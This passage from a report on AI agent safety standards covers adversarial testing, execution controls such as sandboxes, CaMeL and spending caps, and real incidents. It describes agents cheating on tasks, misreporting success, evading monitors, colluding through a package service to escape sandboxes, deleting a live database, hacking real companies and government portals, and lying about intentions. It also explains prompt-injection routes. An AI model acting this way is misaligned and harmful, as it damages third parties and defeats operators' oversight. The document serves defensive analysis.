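The number of test attacks needed depends on how much money a successful attack would cost. If 1% of attacks succeed, a forged invoice for 5,000 euros costs the wholesaler an average of 50 euros per attempt. If the firm raised the payment limit to 500,000 euros, it would need to show a success rate of no more than 0.01% to keep the average loss the same. That would take about 30,000 test attacks without a success, which would cost far more than keeping the current limit.

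All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would send, but usually neither is true. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates and still found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one contestant. If the firm tests its agent with the same forged invoice 300 times, it learns little about how the agent would handle a different one.

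A case from August 2026 shows that a clean test result can be badly misleading. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test a mode of Claude Code in which software, instead of the user, approves the agent's actions. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

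If all 720 runs were independent, the first result would rule out a rate above about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always came out the same way, there were effectively only 72 trials and the limit is about 4%, still far below 60%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the sample, so they do not cover Rehberger's attack. A standard that sets a number of attempts must also specify how many have to be different, and give a skilled person time to look for new attacks.

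### Rules that agents break without an attacker

Agents sometimes break rules even when nobody has tried to make them. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent counts as cheating if, for example, it tampers with the software that scores its work or reaches its goal by crossing a boundary it should have respected. The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

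The 20 models' cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An accounting firm that chose its model by price could end up with an agent that cheats many times as often as a competitor's agent.

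Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so the low rates are harder to interpret. A model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario gets the same score as one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others. If that one scenario resembled invoice approval, the second model would be much worse for the wholesaler.

Rates of misbehavior also vary widely with the circumstances. The UK institute tested five models on hacking tasks in July 2026 and found attempted cheating in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4 (茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*). METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt to cheat about 80% of the time on an early version of another set of tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions of real use of coding agents. Agents seriously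 misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%, and these groups may overlap.

An agent's behavior also depends on what its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents told that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to see. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. A developer whose agents share a record of past work should test them together, with an example of cheating already in the record.

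The firm can test the invoice agent with a genuine 12,000-euro invoice that is due today, while the person who approves large payments is unavailable. The agent fails if it splits the payment. Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is not enough, because most of the models that AISI caught cheating did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

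The 3/n rule applies here as well. If the agent handles 300 such invoices correctly, it might still split one in 100. A busy wholesaler may see several large, urgent invoices a week, so a fault at that rate could appear within the year even if no criminal is involved.

### Training to the test

A published pass mark gives developers a reason to train for the test instead of for security. They could train the model to refuse known attacks and pass, while the agent remained open to others. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks far better than its predecessor, yet new ones succeeded against it 81% of the time. Training on the test would have produced much the same result, though this doesn't prove that anyone did so. Zorz reports research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack.

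The usual reply is to publish the method and keep the questions secret. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard with regular updates from new competitions, and Dziemian and colleagues aim to run a round with new scenarios every quarter.

New rounds are necessary even if nobody leaks anything. Gray Swan gives model companies the attacks that worked on their own models, which helps them fix weaknesses but means those attacks are no longer a fair test. A provider's servers also receive every test item that testers send to its model, so testers should treat an attack as public once they have used it.

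A developer whose agent fails a secret test cannot easily tell whether the agent or the test was at fault, and has to trust the tester. That trust is a concern because AI companies sponsor the competitions that rank their models. Publishing old test items is a partial remedy. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones, so outsiders can examine the method without learning how to attack the most widely used agents.

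Changing the attacks between rounds also makes scores hard to compare. If the success rate of attacks on an agent falls from 3% to 1%, the agent may have improved or the new attacks may have been weaker. Testers can tell which by also running the same unchanged older agent in every round. If its rate falls as well, the new attacks were weaker.

Secrecy and fresh attacks answer most of the objection, but testers who are short of time will tend to write variations on last quarter's attacks. The skill of someone like Rehberger is also hard to standardise, so passing the test should never be the only safeguard for an agent with access to a large sum of money.

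### What a standard should require

The evidence supports requiring an adversarial test before launch and again whenever an earlier result expires or the agent changes. Someone who did not build the agent should run the test, and if the agent could cause large losses, that person should come from outside the company. Software can carry out most of the attacks, but a skilled human should also have time to attack the agent, because in studies by CAISI and by Nasr and colleagues, people found weaknesses that stock attacks had missed.

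The attacker in the test should know the agent's instructions, tools and limits, control any material that outsiders can send to the agent, and see each result before trying again. This gives the attacker a little more than most real fraudsters have, but it requires nothing extra from the tester and avoids arguments about what a criminal might find out.

By default, the test should include at least 300 different attempts for each serious forbidden action. This number is based on accepting a rate of about 1%, which is suitable for the invoice agent with its 5,000-euro limit, but an agent with access to larger sums needs more attempts. The tester should also repeat the most promising attacks 25 times each, as CAISI did, and run 300 ordinary tasks that give the agent an incentive to break a rule.

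The report should contain:

- the exact configuration of the agent that was tested
- the attacker's knowledge and access, and the hours that people spent
- attempts, different attacks and successes for each forbidden action, with the highest rate still plausible
- the success rate of the best single attack over repeated attempts
- the share of ordinary tasks completed, with and without an attack

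The criterion for failing the test has to depend on how a limit is enforced. If code is supposed to block an action, such as a payment above 5,000 euros, the developer fails if one attack succeeds, and has to repair the code. If the limit depends on the model, every model in the competitions would fail a test that allowed no successful attacks in any number of attempts. For these limits, the developer should declare a maximum tolerable loss before the test, and fail if the highest plausible success rate, multiplied by the expected number of attacks and the loss from each success, exceeds it. The calculation should use the success rate of the best single attack, since a practised fraudster would send that one.

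On that basis, the invoice agent may well fail. If the best attack works 60% of the time, 100 forged invoices would produce about 60 payments, or 300,000 euros over three days at the daily cap. The firm could then lower the cap, require a bookkeeper's approval for new suppliers, or redesign the agent so that a successful attack does less damage. The report must also list every earlier test of the same version, so that the firm can't pass by repeating the test until it scores better.

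## Experiments and field data on execution controls

If a forged invoice hijacks the invoice agent, the agent can still pay out at most 100,000 euros a day. This limit stays the same if the model improves. Many other controls are less dependable because they stop working once an agent finds a way around them.

### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit holds no matter how capable the agent is. An agent that has never had the password to the company's savings account cannot leak it. A bank that caps payments at 20 a day will refuse the 21st, however cleverly the agent words the request. A soft limit, such as an instruction in the prompt or a badly configured sandbox, works only if the agent is unable or unwilling to get around it.

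Hard limits are the only controls that work the same after a capability jump. When the accounting software firm switches to a new model, the bank's cap works as before, but the new model may quickly find a gap in the sandbox that the old one missed.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, draws a similar distinction between limiting what a model can access and using training and filters, which only affect what it tends to do. Credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, a model that takes an unexpected route or an outside attacker.

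In practice, the hardness of a limit is a matter of degree. An agent could in principle get past even a cap set at the bank, by hacking the bank or persuading an employee there to raise it. A developer can judge a limit by what the agent would have to defeat to get past it. The agent would have to defeat the bank's security for a cap at the bank, the security of the developer's server for a cap in the developer's own code, and nothing for an instruction in the prompt.

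### Identity and short-lived credentials

A tool usually needs a credential to act, such as a token (a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission). A safe design gives the agent a token that covers only its task and expires soon, and keeps more powerful credentials elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a design for the cloud version of Claude Code. The agent works in a sandbox with a limited token that works only with a proxy, a program that relays its requests. The proxy checks the token and the request, for example to confirm that the agent is saving work only to the permitted part of a project. It then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub, which stores the code. The accounting software firm could handle the bank's key in the same way, so that the agent never receives it.

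In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt told the agent to read the cloud credentials on the computer and send them to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences were little help because the instructions came from the user. Either keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented the theft.

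A narrow token does not prevent misuse of the access it grants. If the invoice agent's token allows payments to approved suppliers, a hijacked agent can still pay the wrong approved supplier. Short token lifetimes mostly help against attackers who steal a token and use it later. They do little to limit payments, since an agent that makes one payment a second can use up its daily allowance in 20 seconds.

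IMDA wants every agent to have its own identity. Anthropic treats this as an open question and expects agents to have some identity of their own and also inherit some permissions from their users. NIST is still working on the subject, and the second article in its series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October. A separate token at least lets the wholesaler cancel the agent's access without locking out the bookkeeper.

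### Tool permissions

The next check is whether the agent may use the tool at all. Leaving a tool off the list of allowed tools is a hard limit as long as no tool on the list can do the same job, but general-purpose tools often can.

By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. An interpreter can run almost any program, so allowing Python is close to allowing any command.

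A list of permitted tools also does not stop an agent from misusing a tool on the list. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) measured this in *ToolFence* with AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. They collected the tool calls an agent proposed under attack and added further violations, such as repeating a payment the user had authorised only once. A check on the tool's name let through 89% of the unauthorised calls.

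Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, because a tool on another company's server can change after the developer has approved it.

### Checks on arguments, and CaMeL

A tool's arguments are the inputs to a particular call, such as the recipient and the amount. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but hostile text elsewhere causes the agent to send the $100 to a different account. The tool and the amount are correct, so the software has to check where the account number came from.

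CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, separates trusted commands from untrusted data throughout an agent's work. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design, describes the method. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the bookkeeper's request and descriptions of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program that reads each invoice, looks up the supplier's account in the approved list and makes the payment.
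2. A second model, which has no access to the payment tool, reads the invoices and extracts the suppliers and amounts.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that uses the arguments and their labels to allow or refuse the call.

Hidden text in an invoice cannot add a payment to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. But the text might make the second model report 4,900 euros instead of 490. To catch that, the policy would have to compare the amount with the original order.

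When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, no attacks succeeded, compared with 21.2% without a defence. But the agent completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks, down from 66.3%, and took roughly 13 times as long in a sample of 200 cases. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own design, so they had an interest in the result.

Some of the drawbacks come from planning in advance. The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before receiving any, so it needs the output format beforehand. It also cannot add a step when something unexpected happens.

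These constraints seem to hinder better models less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 112 professional tasks that required several agents to cooperate. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Two models are a small sample, but if the pattern holds, this kind of protection will reduce task completion less as agents become more capable.

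CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One application record contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent treated the record as untrusted, but put the summary into its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted command and emailed the applicants' details to a stranger.

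Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were not adapted to each defence, though, and they never worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection.

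CaMeL also does not stop every attack. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 12.3% of attacks hidden in tool descriptions succeeded against it, as did 35.2% of attacks spread over many records that took effect after several steps. Since CaMeL relies on the planning model, it would not by itself prevent that model from splitting a 12,000-euro invoice into three payments. A policy that added up all payments for the same invoice would prevent this.

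Later designs try to interfere less with the agent's work or to check more. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs. ToolFence lets the agent plan as it goes, but turns the user's request into detailed permissions, which ordinary code enforces. A separate model can grant a missing permission if the task seems to need it. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence also blocked every attack, and the agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, only 2 percentage points fewer than without protection.

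Li and colleagues also measured how much each kind of permission adds, using the banking calls:

| What the permission covers | Unauthorised calls let through |
|---|---|
| The tool | 89% |
| The tool and the source of its arguments | 85% |
| The above and the stage of the task | 45% |
| The above and the number of uses | 6% |

None of these checks blocked a legitimate call. The two large drops partly reflect how many wrong-stage and repeated calls the researchers added, so the pattern might differ in real traffic. The calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request said the attacker's account belonged to a "new landlord". A bookkeeper who copied false bank details from an email into a request would defeat the check in the same way.

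ToolFence did worst against the attacks spread over many records, failing to stop 29.4% of them. The reviewing model, a soft limit in an otherwise fairly hard design, could grant too broad a permission because these attacks sometimes made a harmful action look like a necessary step.

### Human approval

Some calls then wait for a person's approval, which people nearly always give. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts according to figures Anthropic published in May 2026, and 97% according to figures from August. A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

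A research company hired 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model in place of the user reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

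Anthropic published the study when it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers also had less to lose than a bookkeeper paying out her employer's money. That may explain the low overall rate, but not why people became less careful during the session.

Auto mode is a soft limit too, and Rehberger's targeted attack beat it most of the time. Human approval is also likely to weaken as agents improve, because longer, more complicated commands are harder to judge and a capable agent can give a convincing reason for a bad payment.

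Approval seems to work better for rare decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of the rejected plans are probably unwelcome rather than dangerous, but people evidently read them. The invoice agent's bookkeeper should therefore approve new suppliers and changes of bank details, instead of 20 routine payments a day. Ideally she would approve them in the bank's own app, which shows the account the money will go to. If the agent writes the description she sees, a hijacked agent can make a fraudulent payment look normal.

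### Sandboxes and network allowlists

A sandbox restricts which files an agent's code can use and which network addresses it can contact. Both restrictions are needed because a hijacked agent can send out any file it can read if network access is open, and may be able to change the system and escape the sandbox if file access is open.

Sandboxes also reduce the need for approvals. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Code with a sandbox, they saw 84% fewer permission prompts, which could let users give each remaining prompt more attention.

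A working sandbox still allows whatever its settings permit. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and that it can alter any folder it is allowed to write to.

An allowlist, which names the addresses an agent may contact, can permit more than its author intended. An outside researcher reported such a case in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Hidden instructions in a file got the agent to upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the upload through because the agent has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. The company now treats every address on the list as permission to do anything possible at that address. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the current session's token.

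The same applies to the invoice agent, which must be able to contact the bank. If the bank's servers also accept loan applications, the allowlist alone does not stop the agent from applying for a loan.

It is uncertain how long a sandbox would resist a much more capable agent. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held across its products, while parts its own engineers had written sometimes failed. This is one company's experience, and the next model may find flaws in the widely used software too. After agents exceeded their limits in the UK institute's own tests, the institute tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

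A developer should use well-tested components and treat the sandbox as a soft limit. A computer with no network connection is much closer to a hard limit, but few useful office agents can work offline.

### Spending caps and the most the agent can lose

The invoice agent's cap limits the direct loss to 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 euros a day. This limit does not depend on the attack success rate or anything else about the model. If the agent splits an invoice to avoid asking for approval, the parts still count toward the same daily allowance.

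The total loss also depends on how long a fraud lasts. If it starts on Friday evening and the bookkeeper notices on Monday morning, the agent may have used four days' allowances, or 400,000 euros. If the wholesaler gives the agent a separate account with 150,000 euros in it and no overdraft, the agent can't lose more than that, even if nobody checks for a month.

An agent can exceed a limit of 20 payments a day if the software counts them poorly. If the counter resets at midnight, the agent can make 20 payments just before and 20 just after, so it is better to count payments over the previous 24 hours. If two copies of the agent run at once, both may read a total of 19 and make another payment, bringing the total to 21. ToolFence avoids this by reserving each use before the action takes place.

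The 20-payment cap is hardest to bypass if the bank enforces it. An agent that broke out of its sandbox might change the developer's payment code or find the key to the bank account, but the bank would still refuse the 21st payment. If the bank doesn't offer a cap, the separate account gives much of the same protection.

A spending cap misses several other harms:

| Harm | Why the cap misses it | A harder limit |
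|---|---|---|
| Leaked prices and bank details | No money moves | Give the agent reference codes instead of account numbers, and withhold other data it does not need |
| A corrupted ledger | A person may later pay a debt that does not exist | Let the agent add entries but not change or delete them, and have a person match new debts to orders |
| Unpaid suppliers | An attacker can use up the day's 20 payments | Give each supplier a separate allowance |
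| Fraudulent messages to staff | An employee releases the money | Give the agent no tool for sending messages |

The corrupted ledger could be the most expensive of these. If the agent records a false debt of 300,000 euros and the bookkeeper pays it herself, the agent's cap does not apply. A developer who counted only the payments the agent can make would seriously underestimate the risk.

### Logs and shutdown

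Logs can reduce how many days a harmful action continues, but they do not block it. Anthropic points out that even a log the agent cannot alter may not reveal a leak through a permitted route, because it just records a successful, authorised call. For payments, the wholesaler's bank statement, which the agent did not write, is a better record. Comparing it with the company's orders every morning would reveal most frauds within a day.

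Isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Cowork ran. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but these do not provide live monitoring. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening.

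The last control is shutdown. Stopping the agent's program works only if the developer knows where every copy is running. Cancelling the agent's token should come first, because it cuts off every copy that uses that token. Neither step recovers money the agent has already sent. Since the invoice agent could spend its daily allowance of 100,000 euros in under a minute, a fast shutdown mainly protects the next day's allowance.

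In September 2026, Nvidia announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which is meant to put monitoring and shutdown beyond an agent's reach. According to NVIDIA (2026), its two main parts are OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes on the main processor, and Sentry, which monitors them from a separate chip. The company says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its software boundary (Gibson, 2026, *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar*). OpenShell is open-source and also works with other makers' hardware, while Sentry runs on Nvidia's own chips.

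These are the vendor's claims, but the design makes sense because an agent that took over the main processor would still have to defeat a second device. However, the separate chip can only enforce the rules it has, so if those rules permit payments to any approved supplier, it will not stop a payment to the wrong approved supplier.

### A hard limit for every serious harm

A standard should require the developer to list the serious harms an agent's access makes possible and to set at least one hard limit on each. If no hard limit is practical, the developer should remove the access or show, through adversarial tests, that the expected loss is tolerable. The developer should also state the largest possible loss if every soft limit failed at once.

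For an agent that handles money or confidential data, the minimum should include:

- a separate, short-lived token, with more powerful credentials out of the agent's reach
- refusal by default of any tool or network address that is not on a list
- checks on the source of important arguments, such as account numbers
- a cap on total spending, which the bank enforces if it can
- a person's approval for rare actions that are hard to reverse
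- logs the agent cannot change, and a rehearsed way to cancel its token

The hard limits are easy to test because the tester does not need the model. A simple script can replace it and request a payment of 5,001 euros, a 21st payment, a payment to an unlisted account and a connection to an unknown address. The software should refuse all four. If only the model changes, the developer has to retest just the soft limits, such as sandboxes, filters and human approval.

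*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems while they run, and finds that 15 are based on technology already in commercial use. Their reliability varies considerably, but those outside the model can still work after the model is retrained.

### Whether tight limits make agents useless

The main objection is that an agent this restricted will not be worth having. The CaMeL results support this, since a company that loses a third of its agent's completed work may switch the protection off. Users already turn off milder controls, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring.

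Rules that are too rigid make agents measurably less useful. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's ability to grant missing permissions, the share of tasks an agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defence.

But limits can also make an agent more useful. The sandbox that cut permission prompts by 84% let Claude Code work with fewer interruptions. The wholesaler can let its agent pay routine invoices unsupervised because a cap limits how much the business can lose in a day. Without the cap, a careful owner would want somebody to check every payment.

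The objection is weak for agents with narrow jobs. The invoice agent needs few tools, and its developer knows in advance what a normal payment looks like. If the agent reaches its cap at the end of a busy month, the bookkeeper will have to pay the remaining invoices herself or raise the limit for a day, which is a minor inconvenience compared with an unlimited loss.

The objection is much stronger for agents that write software or do research, because nobody can list every command they will need. A standard should let these agents use general-purpose tools inside the sandbox and set hard limits at its boundary by withholding credentials, restricting network access and capping spending. It should not require CaMeL or any other particular design, because the reduction in completed tasks still varies so much between designs and models.

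## Incidents in which agents exceeded their limits

In 2026, agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into the computers of real organisations, mostly during tests. Many break-ins began with an internet connection that the testers thought was closed. The public often learned of them only months later. The cases are therefore good evidence for requirements on containment and reporting, but weaker evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

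### Replit's deleted database

An early case, in July 2025, involved an agent from the company Replit that builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts, and it could change the live database. After nine days of work, Lemkin told it to freeze the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article reposted on a Spanish university blog. When he came back, the agent had deleted the database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

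The agent had received repeated instructions not to make changes, and it reportedly also produced fake data and test results, according to AI Incident Database's *Replit*. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it told him the deletion couldn't be undone, but The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered databases. Replit recovered the data.

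The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. An execution control, such as a credential that can read live data but not delete it, would have prevented the loss with any model. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that Replit later separated its databases. Testing the agent on ordinary tasks during a freeze might have exposed the problem before launch, and a rehearsed recovery would have shortened the disruption. An upgrade review would have helped only if a recent change had caused the fault. A reporting duty would have added little, since Lemkin made the incident public himself.

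### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's agents were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent tries to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact the connection was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains. The agents also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. Four models broke into real systems:

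- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. Its written reasoning noted that the company was real, but it continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
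- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching old records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found the first three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

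Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A script that tried to contact an outside address before each run would have exposed the open connection. Upgrade reviews that covered the test environment would have offered several chances to find it, since four different models took the tests. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so live monitoring would have shortened the incidents.

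Anthropic's pre-release tests of the models gave no warning of behaviour this severe, partly because they had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and that could not be solved within its scope.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus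 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the research model may have stopped only by chance, because it carried on in most reruns.

A standard therefore can't depend on an agent to notice that its target is real, and it shouldn't depend on a monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tried one such monitor on the old transcripts, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors need to check what an agent does and which addresses it contacts.

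### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks, in sandboxes without direct internet access. The sandboxes could contact an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could contact the internet. Agents that were supposed to work alone used the service to leave each other messages and to get online, where they looked for answers to the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

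The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but had misjudged how OpenAI would grade the tasks, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

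OpenAI found the agents through a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. There had been earlier warnings. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service without realising what the messages meant, and the tests resumed.

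A simple connection check would probably have passed this sandbox, since OpenAI had tested it and the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. A stricter execution control, with no route to any internet-connected service, would have been more reliable. OpenAI had monitoring software but was not running it on these tests. It says its late-August system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though by then it had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. Acting on the May warnings would have given the company about six weeks. An upgrade review might also have helped, because OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

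The difficulty of the tasks made the problem worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up has a reason to look for a way out of the sandbox.

### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Irregular had again given a model internet access by mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributed the incident to a configuration error. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" on American public radio. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta did not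 name the victim but promised a full retrospective.

In an earlier case, Google's Gemini models got onto the open web in May through another apparent misconfiguration while Irregular was testing them, and broke into three companies' servers. They reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The Wall Street Journal broke the story in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

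The same connection check would have prevented both cases. Better tests of Meta's or Google's models would not have closed the connection. Reporting could have helped other companies, since Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the same testing firm. If the first company to discover a fault had been required to tell the firm, and the firm had been required to tell its other customers, those customers could have checked their own runs.

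Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office called "misconfigurations" unacceptable when the stakes are so high. In a letter, it asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties for tests of frontier models (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

### Government websites

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Its task was to research public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files, and that this may be the first known case of an agent hacking a government website. The agent did not access anyone's medical records.

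OpenAI discovered the breach, but the Australian government did not hear about it until about three months after it happened. The company apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have told the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

This agent needed the web for its research and nobody had asked it to hack anything, so a rule that cuts off the internet during hacking tests would not have applied. A list of permitted websites might not have stopped it either, because the portal was an obvious source of figures on medicines and could have been on the list. Limiting the agent to reading public pages would have been more useful, as would a monitor that stopped it when it tried to get past a login or another barrier. Prompt reporting would have given the government three more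 months to check its systems.

Other reported incidents vary in seriousness. The New York Times found at least four more in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to break into government and university sites, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing, according to Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). In contrast, OpenAI's agents accessed only public information on two US Securities and Exchange Commission sites, and the company found no sign of a compromise there, CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

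The UK government's AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. Semafor reported that the model wrote malicious code, used fake accounts to urge a developer to add it to a project, and then lied about its intentions. Tests that require internet access need a stated scope and a monitor that can stop the run, because checking that the connection is closed can't work for them.

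### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Its term "super intelligence agents" mostly refers to today's most capable agents.

The document defines a control incident as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agents to take those actions. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

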